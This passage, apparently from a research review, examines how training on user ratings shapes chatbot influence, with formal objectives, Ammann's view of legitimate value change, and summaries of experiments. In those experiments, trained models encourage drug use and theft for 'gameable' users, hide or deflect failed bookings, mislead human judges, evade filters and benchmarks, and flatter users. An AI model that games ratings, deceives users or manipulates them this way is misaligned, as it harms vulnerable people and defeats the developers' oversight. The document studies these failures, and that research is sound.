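But a longer horizon can also make a system account for later harms. Clickbait earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will favour it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a system that plans further ahead might learn to make people addicted instead. No horizon length is safe for every kind of influence. In one constructed example, influence is impossible in a single step, possible but not worthwhile for the system over two to five, worthwhile over six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards.

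A system may also plan further ahead than its developers think. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. It appears short-sighted because it considers one choice at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session, and developers regularly retrain it on sessions that the recommender has shaped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges on the strategy a long-term planner would have chosen.

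### Influence that every version of the person accepts

The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A way of behaving, π, is unambiguously desirable if

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give it. Among the options that pass, the system picks one on which no other could improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck would be worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, although the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better.

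In Bob's case, exposure fails because his natural self scores it at −300 and inaction at +30. Inaction always passes because the test compares every option with it, and here it is the only option that passes. One objecting version of the person is enough to block an influence, so the vaccine correction may also fail if the woman who believes the myth would rather hear nothing than hear that she is wrong.

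Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that the test is very conservative. When it permits only inaction, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that feeds people conspiracy theories, but much less so for one that corrects a medical myth. Because any version of the person can veto a change, the test favours the status quo even when other versions would have been glad of the change.

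### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energises her, and once energised she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same rules for how his state changes. Yet many people who object to what happens to Bob will approve of what happens to Diana.

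Seven of the eight objectives depend only on the scores and on how actions change the person, so they must treat Bob and Diana alike. Privileged reward can treat them differently, but only if someone separately decides to trust natural Bob and energised Diana. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the mathematical structure alone may not reveal it.

Their argument rests on intuitions that not everyone shares. Perhaps Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch and the trainer is being paternalistic, in which case we should treat the two cases alike. The model may also leave out whatever makes conspiracy theories worse than exercise, such as their falsehood or their effect on health. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could capture everything relevant in scores collected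 from people. Someone would also have to decide that truth or health matters before adding it to the model, and the formula was meant to replace that kind of judgement. User-feedback training provides even less information, because a thumbs-up conveys far less than the scores in these examples.

### Legitimate value change

If we cannot distinguish Bob from Diana by their scores, we might be able to by how each of them changed. In the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. An AI system should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change. The lock-in that initial reward produces would violate the second requirement by preventing legitimate change.

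Ammann judges a change in values by its process rather than by whether the new values are good, because a person's standards for judging values may change along with the values. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. For example, one man suspects that there is more to jazz than he can hear, and goes to concerts until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only his change was legitimate. Someone whose video feed gradually turns them into a jazz fan falls somewhere in between.

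This can explain why Bob and Diana deserve different verdicts, based on facts the scores don't include. If Diana chose the trainer and can turn it off whenever she likes, she directs the change. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, and they may teach him to distrust anyone who could help him abandon them. But if someone installed the trainer on Diana's phone without asking and she cannot turn it off, her case starts to resemble his.

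The criterion also counts against some changes that few people would call illegitimate. A person who takes an antidepressant may come to want different things without steering the change, and having a child changes people's values in ways they can neither foresee nor undo. Choosing the process freely at the start is not enough to make it legitimate, because people also join cults freely. The cult's later methods exploit its members' psychology, but saying when a method does that brings us back to definitions by method. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy, not a complete one.

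Later writers agree that some such criterion is needed but have not settled on one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers serving the preferences people would have if better informed. This handles people who change their minds because they learn something, but not people whose informed preferences themselves change. Serving their current preferences instead risks manipulating them, and preventing that would require a way to tell legitimate from illegitimate preference change.

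Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to govern how people's preferences develop over time. They note that societies already shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking, so shaping preferences cannot be wrong in itself. In their view, people's values should develop coherently, rest on good evidence, be ones they endorse on reflection, and be safe from manipulation. These are sensible aims for a developer, but using them to define manipulation would be circular because one of them is safety from manipulation.

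*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also requires endorsement on reflection, together with disclosure, reversibility, a way to contest the influence, and independent measures of wellbeing. The more power a system has over preferences, the stricter these requirements become. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real use of chatbots, instead counts a value judgement as distorted if it does not reflect the user's "authentic values".

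Reflection and authenticity both leave open who should judge. Alice, content with her fast food, might think carefully about how her assistant soothed her and still endorse it, but the Alice who asked for help with her diet would not, even after equally careful thought. Independent measures such as blood pressure avoid relying on either Alice's judgement, but someone must decide how much blood pressure matters compared with a life free of worry about food. Reversibility seems more promising, since one can check whether Alice can still change course without deciding which Alice is right.

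### The patient, the writer and the vaccine myth

The patient is better off measured against any of the three baselines, unless a rival would have reassured her better. She sleeps, what she has heard is true, and neither her frightened self nor her calm self is likely to object. The twin's reply gets the same verdict, because she hears the same words and would have been in the same position without them. Someone who thinks only effects matter will accept this. Any harm from the twin's training must appear in its other conversations, for instance with a woman who puts off treatment because it soothed her.

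The writer's case resembles Derek's. If encouragement leads him to finish a good novel, both his earlier self, who was about to give up, and his later self may be grateful. But if he spends five years on a book that nobody wants, his later self could reasonably wish the chatbot had kept quiet. His natural course was to give up, which may have been wise. The encouragement helps or harms him much later, so his rating on the day shows only that he enjoyed hearing it.

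The woman who gives up the vaccine myth is grateful too, and most people would say that she is better off. But her gratitude is weak evidence of that, because she might have been just as grateful if the chatbot had converted her to the myth. Ammann's criterion gives a better reason to approve of the correction, since the woman can check the evidence, look for replies to it and change her mind again. On most accounts of what is good for people, having a true belief about her child's vaccination would also count in favour of the correction, but this reason depends on the facts about vaccines, not on her judgement.

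### From comfort to dependence

With the widower, the harm may build up so gradually that no single rating reflects it. Suppose each conversation raises his mood by 1 point that evening. Because he makes a little less effort to see other people, it also lowers his mood by 0.05 points on every later evening. After *n* evenings, the total effect on his mood is

*n* − 0.05 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

This comes to +8.25 after 30 evenings, zero after 41 and −147.5 after 100. On the hundredth evening, his mood after talking to the chatbot is almost 4 points lower than if he had never used it. Without that evening's conversation, it would have been almost 5 points lower.

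The user has reason to tap the thumbs-up every evening, because he feels 1 point better than if he had not opened the app. The chatbot always helps him compared with not talking to it that evening, but in the end it does him great harm compared with never having used it. Ratings of single replies naturally reflect the first comparison. If he keeps rating by how much better he feels than before he opened the app, his ratings will never fall, so a longer planning horizon won't correct the problem. If he rated by how he felt overall, his ratings would fall, and a system that planned far enough ahead would have an incentive to avoid the damage.

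For another widower, an hour of company could give him the confidence to ring a friend, so that each conversation makes the following evenings better. If a developer looked only at the average across users, the benefit to men like him could hide the harm to those the chatbot held back, just as an 80% survival rate hid the deaths that the harsh treatment caused.

We might also ask the widower himself. After a year he may say that he prefers the chatbot to his friends, who are tactless and go home early, though that answer might have horrified him when he first opened the app. Judging by final reward means accepting his present view and ignoring the earlier one. Judging by initial reward means the opposite, so the chatbot would keep offering him whatever he wanted in the first weeks of grief, long after he might have moved on. If we counted his friends instead of asking him, we would be deciding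 for him that friends matter more than feeling understood.

Dependence is not always harmful, either. A widower who relies on his sister's nightly phone call also feels worse when she can't ring, and nobody thinks she has manipulated him. By Ammann's criterion, we should ask whether he chose to rely on the chatbot and could rely on it less if he wanted to. At first he probably could. But each evening with it may leave him with slightly fewer people to call, so a change he once directed can become one he can no longer reverse. This could happen without any change in his ratings or in the kind of replies that helped him at the beginning.

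## Training experiments: what chatbots learn when simulated users rate them

The widower's case shows how ratings could reward a chatbot every evening for slowly harming a user. To find out whether training leads to this behaviour, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained small models on ratings and examined their replies. They mostly used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their early work showed that such training can go badly wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often today's much larger models behave this way.

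### A thumbs-up from a simulated user

Collecting ratings from real people would have meant repeatedly giving them a misbehaving chatbot, which Williams and colleagues thought very costly and possibly unethical. They used language models as users instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A copy of Llama 3 then decided how each user would rate a reply, except in one setting where its ratings were not realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini took over. Training ran in rounds:

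1. The latest version of the chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. The rating model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the average weighted by these probabilities becomes the reward.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO, which can learn from separate good and bad examples, makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely.

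Williams and colleagues repeated the rounds until ratings stopped rising, in each of four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking | No mention of errors, although the booking tool keeps failing and the user can't see this | To claim success, to discourage the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had failed |
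| Advice on actions | A good experience after an undecided user goes ahead with something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To endorse even extreme views |

Llama 3 had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most conversations, though it was sycophantic about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked whether she could take medication from work, sell it, and replace it once she had won. The trained chatbot called her plan clever, told her it wasn't stealing, and advised her on how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models also became more harmful with this training, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. The habits sometimes carried over to new situations, as when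 a model trained only on giving advice also lied consistently about bookings.

Much of this differs from the influence in the four cases. In therapy talk and politics, the conversation is a single exchange and the simulated user's wishes stay fixed. One type of user, for example, was described as someone who "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The chatbot earned its rating by giving these users what they already wanted. In the other two settings it did change users, either by giving them a false belief about a booking or by persuading them to do something that put them in a better mood. Williams and colleagues considered calling the behaviour "feedback tampering", but thought that term better suited to deeper and more lasting changes in a person, so they called it feedback gaming. The therapy results are therefore good evidence that training can make a chatbot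 pander to harmful wishes, but weaker evidence about chatbots that earn ratings by changing how people feel.

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Williams and colleagues divided their simulated therapy users into two groups, because many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than have a bad habit approved. The chatbot's notes described "gameable" users as gullible or too dependent on it, and these users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The other users could make their own decisions and rewarded it for advising against such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

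A model trained with 10% gameable users gave different advice when a few words in the notes changed. Pedro, a restaurant owner, has been off methamphetamine for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. If the notes said he treated the therapist's words as absolute truth, the model told him to take a small hit. If they said he was willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family, it praised him for three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

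The chatbot could also identify gameable users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned this faster than it had learned to recognise gullible users. In a harder version, both groups opened with identical messages and there were no notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users. Their ratings also led it to give harmful replies in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded such replies.

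This experiment comes close to the comparison between an original and its twin. Someone who read only the sensible advice to Pedro would think the chatbot was a decent counsellor. But the same system gives the opposite advice when the notes suggest he will reward it, although methamphetamine is just as dangerous for him. A tester using Klenk's check for indifference would look for this kind of discrepancy, and would need little expertise here to know what an honest adviser would have said. The comparison doesn't show that ratings produced the good advice, because Llama 3 gave good advice before this training. The training may have left that advice unchanged wherever users continued to reward it.

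### Safety data and filters

One of the two ways Williams and colleagues tried to repair the training was to mix in examples from publicly available safety datasets, hoping to keep the chatbot from trying the most harmful replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

The other was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove bad ones before the chatbot learned from them. They compared four versions of this filter:

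- a general instruction to flag harmful replies;
- a long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty, privacy and professional boundaries;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with any conversation above 2 removed;
- the general instruction again, but with flagged conversations kept as thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four filters was clearly best, and combining their advantages did not always help. The reasons for failure differed between settings. In therapy talk and politics, the judge identified most of the bad replies, and the remaining conversations were much less harmful. Yet the chatbot trained on them still learned to produce replies that the judge would have removed, possibly because the best-rated of the remaining replies still leaned towards approval and each round pushed the chatbot further that way.

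In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour. After filtered training, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned instead to discourage the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

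The filter removed false claims that a booking went through, which nearly everyone would condemn and the traveller would probably discover. It left remarks about the weather, which are hard to judge without knowing why the assistant made them. Such a remark may be true, and a good travel agent might make it too. It was wrong here because the assistant had already tried and failed to book the trip, and was steering the user away from asking about it.

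The set-up may have made this evasion easier to learn. The assistant's instructions said that users would not know about errors unless it mentioned them. They also told it to handle errors gracefully and said that giving ticket details after an error was unhelpful. Clearer instructions might make the assistant more honest, at least at first, but users who disliked errors would still rate it lower for admitting them.

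### What the benchmarks missed

Developers often check a new model with standard tests, so Williams and colleagues ran three on their trained chatbots. The first measured whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The second measured whether it comments more warmly on a poem, argument or solution when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third counted how often it completed unfinished sentences with toxic text.

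Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original Llama 3. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the differences in score disappeared. Mixing in safety data improved the scores but left the therapy chatbot about as harmful as before, so the scores became a worse guide to behaviour.

These results are less surprising because a quiz question gives a chatbot no sign that it is talking to someone who will reward bad advice about gambling, so nothing in it prompts the chatbot to behave as it does with such a person. To reveal this behavior, a test would have to include the cues the chatbot learned to respond to, and an outside tester may not know that one of them is a liking for red. Developers have an advantage because they can examine replies to the kinds of conversations used in training. But in the booking and advice settings, even a judge model that read those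 conversations often failed to detect anything wrong.

### The model's stated reasons

Williams and colleagues investigated why the therapy chatbot behaved as it did by giving it a scratchpad, a space to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not had during training. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. When it told Pedro to take methamphetamine, for example, it wrote that he needed to keep his job and that its duty was to help him feel worthy and hopeful. In the same passage, it wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy.

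The chatbot's reasoning could also misstate the facts to support its advice. In a case written to leave no room for excuses, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. In one scratchpad, the chatbot reversed this and wrote that the doctors were certain he would die if he didn't take it. Only one of 20 replies to this case advised against the drug. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do.

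The booking assistant's scratchpads are closer to the reassurance in the patient's case. A user hoped to visit Bali but was worried about monkeys at the temples, and the search for flights failed. Before training, the assistant planned to apologise for the error. After training on ratings, it wrote that "mentioning the error is not helpful" and that the user should feel confident about the trip. After filtered training, it planned to acknowledge the worry about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations, which it called a "helpful and reassuring response". A kind travel agent might write the same words, but would also mention that the flight search had failed.

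If these notes accurately record the chatbot's reasoning, some of them are evidence that it intended to manipulate users. In a few, the chatbot described exploiting the user's vulnerabilities without appealing to wellbeing. But Williams and colleagues point out that language models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reach an answer. They also told the chatbot to keep asking itself why until it found the root of its motivation, which may have led it to give motives it would not otherwise have mentioned.

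The chatbot's behaviour is better evidence that it had learned which users reward which advice. That alone doesn't establish that it was aiming for the rating, because it may only have learned to encourage people whose notes mention red, just as the CoinRun program learned to run to the right. In Ward's test of intent, researchers would promise the chatbot a high rating in advance and check whether its advice changed. Williams and colleagues did not try this.

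### People misled about correct answers

Llama 3 learned to exploit another copy of itself, but real people might be harder to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the output was correct. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. For each task, they judged output on 250 problems without knowing whether it came from a model before or after training.

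During training, automated scores stood in for human ratings. The two models that answered questions learned from reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. After training, people approved more of the output from all three models, but it was correct barely more often.

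| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong output judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

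The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which problems it got wrong. The judges also made no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

Wen and colleagues read the models' output to see what training had changed. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, the argument supported the wrong answer throughout, with better-chosen quotations or more convincing invented evidence. The programs the models wrote became harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

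For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained other models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. In the vaccine case, too, we could tell from a system's mistakes whether it was trained to be correct or only to appear so.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about intent. Other researchers had built a detector that used a model's internal workings to identify flawed programs, and it was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tested a similar detector on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no hidden plan to mislead anyone, or it may have had one that the detector couldn't recognise.

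People with more time might have caught more errors. The judges also had not told the models about themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether users who do are easier to exploit.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

In these experiments, training on ratings or a substitute for them made models worse. Research from 2026 makes it less clear whether ratings are also the main source of ordinary sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences should increase it. In the standard mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

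Suppose a model agrees with the vaccine myth in a proportion *p* of its replies. Let every reply that agrees have a reward of 1 and every reply that corrects the user have a reward of 0. After training, the proportion that agree is

*p* *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*p* *e*<sup>β</sup> + 1 − *p*).

With β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees about 40% of the time afterwards, and one that agreed 1% of the time agrees 2.7% of the time. A model that never agreed still never does. Optimisation here amplifies whichever existing tendency the reward favours. If corrections had the higher reward, the same training would reduce agreement.

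Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias to the people who compare replies. If these people favour agreement, a reward model trained on their preferences will too. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement with a false belief above correction, and this gap changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose an agreement penalty, the smallest reduction in reward that prevents this stage of training from increasing sycophancy. They define sycophancy only as agreement with a false belief, so the penalty would not stop a chatbot from comforting a widower in a way that makes him dependent.

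Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how much preference training adds to sycophancy in practice. They used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After learning to predict text (pretraining), a model learns to imitate example replies (instruction tuning), then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies (preference training). The researchers gave each copy three tests of sycophancy, for a total of nine comparisons across the three models.

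After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For example, Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion 72% of the time after pretraining, 85% after instruction tuning and 92% after preference training. But preference training made Tülu 3 give in less often when users pushed back against its correct answers.

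The findings don't rule out preferences as a partial cause of sycophancy. For all three models, preferred replies were on average more sycophantic than rejected ones, as measured from the models' internal activity. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the instruction data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. The new models could have learned earlier raters' taste for agreement by imitating those examples. Developers still chose the examples, so they would influence the models even if ratings were removed from the last stage of training.

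In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have disagreed partly because they were measuring two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim made alongside a question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is capitulation, when a model drops its answer because the user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models for both behaviours, using multiple-choice questions.

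For deference, they measured how far a claim moved the model as well as whether its answer changed. If *p*(A) is the probability it gives its own answer and *p*(B) the probability it gives the suggested one, its lead is

log *p*(A) − log *p*(B).

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. A push of 3 changes the answer of a model whose lead is 2, but not of one whose lead is 5. Training after pretraining increased models' leads, so they could change fewer answers even if users' claims pushed them just as much.

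Yao and colleagues found that every model that had only been pretrained already showed deference, giving a professor's claim more weight than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Capitulation mostly appeared after further training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models largely kept their answers, while most later versions abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was worst after instruction tuning and decreased with preference training, but in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

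Yang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models often gave in to objections seems to contradict this, but the two sets of results may be compatible because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues' objections escalated from simple disagreement to reasons and citations, whereas a bare "are you sure?" adds no new information. The pretrained model from which Tülu 3 was built gave in to 59% of the objections in Yang and colleagues' test. In Yao and colleagues' test, the same model usually resisted the bare objection but switched about half the time when the user named another answer.

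All these models are small, and none was trained on repeated ratings from the people it talked to. The results show where much of the sycophancy in such models comes from. They don't undermine Williams and colleagues' finding that, in therapy conversations, training on ratings led a previously well-behaved model to encourage drug use.

### Ratings from real users

Meta's tests did use the reactions of real users. When choosing hearts as a training signal, Han and colleagues found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot in the following weeks. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. They treat this as a sign that hearts reflect satisfaction, but users might also stay because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

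In one of their examples, a user is having a bad day. The earlier version of the chatbot invited the user to talk and ended by asking what was on their mind. The version trained on hearts offered similar sympathy, but added that tough times are temporary and ended with a list of resources instead of a question. Overall, the two versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The resources might help someone who needs a crisis line, but someone who wanted to talk might feel dismissed.

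A chatbot that ends conversations early would at least be less likely to keep the widower up all night. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, developed Meta's social characters to increase how many people used them and how much. The most successful version raised the amount of use by 19.4% in a week-long test. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. We can't tell from these figures whether the characters became better company or harder to leave.

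One version's failure helps to distinguish exploiting a reward model from exploiting people. A reward model based on conversations with users scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and use fell by 2.9% in the live test. The chatbot had learned to score well on a prediction of what people like, but people were not impressed. Wen and colleagues' models also learned from substitutes for human judgement, but they went on to mislead actual people.

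### Whether anyone tested legitimate comfort

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected high ratings and good behaviour to conflict. This was a sensible way to test whether training can produce serious harm, and it made the results easy to judge, since almost everyone agrees that a therapist shouldn't recommend methamphetamine. But because of this choice, the experiments provide little evidence about the four cases, in which the reply is at least arguably good for the person who rewards it.

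The therapy users who were not gameable are the closest thing to a test of legitimate support. They rewarded honest advice and continued to get it, often in warm terms, so training on ratings need not destroy good support when users value it. But all of them had a harmful habit that they wanted the chatbot to discourage. None was a frightened patient who needed accurate reassurance or a widower who wanted company. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They therefore could not test dependence that builds over months.

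Good comfort would also have been hard to identify with these experiments' measures. In therapy talk, the main result was a judge model's score for harm. A separate manipulation score counted behaviour "intended to control, influence, or deceive the user" to achieve a specific outcome, which could cover encouraging the writer to finish his novel. The filter based on a list of principles ruled out replies intended to build a personal relationship with the user, so it might have removed the widower's conversations however much they helped him. One of Yang and colleagues' three tests counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so part of any increase in that score after instruction tuning may be ordinary kindness.

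A better experiment on reassurance would use patients who are equally frightened but have different chances of having cancer. Researchers could train one chatbot on the patients' ratings and another on whether patients end up with an accurate idea of their chances. They could then check whether the first chatbot soothed everyone regardless of those chances. Wen and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because their questions had known answers, which medical statistics could supply in the patient's case. In the widower's case, researchers would first have to decide how much company from a chatbot is good for him.

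## What people reward: experiments with users and records of deployed chatbots

Experiments with real people can reduce the risks that led Williams and colleagues to simulate their users. Researchers fix a chatbot's behaviour in advance, let people talk to it for a few minutes, and then ask them what they believe and how they rate the chatbot. Companies also have records of how millions of users rated ordinary conversations. Both sources show which kinds of influence the ratings would favour, though not what a model would learn from them.

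### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can flatter someone without agreeing with what they said. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but pleases them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy and measure it by how often replies endorse the user's actions.

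They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

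Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

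| | First imagined quarrel experiment | Second imagined quarrel experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. In the letter, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

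People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and often described it as "objective" or "fair", although its replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither tone nor supposed authorship changed how much the reply shifted participants' judgement of the quarrel. But participants rated the same words lower when they believed an AI had written them, so a low rating doesn't show that a reply had little influence.

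These experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. In the live chat, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story. Some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that told them so would have given good advice. This is less of a problem for the imagined quarrels, which Reddit users had already judged, though Reddit users have their own norms. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone's relationships suffered.

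### Accuracy and approval

If people like to hear that they are right, a chatbot that sticks to the facts may get lower ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to look for reasons to agree and to criticise only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

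Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested all four models on standard questions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. In another, the model read two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and the researchers counted how often it told both sides that they were not at fault.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides they were not at fault |
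|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The second test is a practical way to look for the indifference Klenk describes, since a model that routinely finds both parties blameless is not basing its verdicts on what they did.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the other three, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions received similar ratings to the baseline, which was already agreeable.

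Participants changed their position in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the objective version and the baseline. But they became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. The ratings suggest that most participants did not enjoy this, though someone who values having their certainty tested might find it helpful.

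In a second study, 198 other people asked for feedback on short emails they had written to complain about noisy neighbours. Those who used the objective version added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails, as scored by an automated grader, did not differ significantly. So the objective feedback, though less popular, was not clearly more useful, at least for this task.

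Users may have rated the objective version lower because it disagreed or because it sounded blunt when it did, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone made little difference to ratings, which suggests that agreement itself matters, but they did not test different ways of disagreeing. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody who rated the strongly sycophantic version highly had seen it abandon a correct answer. Still, a developer with only these users' ratings would not have discovered that one popular version gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

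### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

In these studies the chatbot pleased people by agreeing with them. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* instead tested whether a chatbot could push people towards a position chosen for them. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements. They assigned participants to one of three groups:

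- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and with orders not to deceive.
- A third read cards containing one-sided arguments and did not talk to a chatbot.

The researchers measured process and outcome separately. For process, a judge model counted replies that used any of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or made-up urgency. For outcome, the researchers recorded whether people's beliefs moved towards the hidden goal and whether people would act on those beliefs, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

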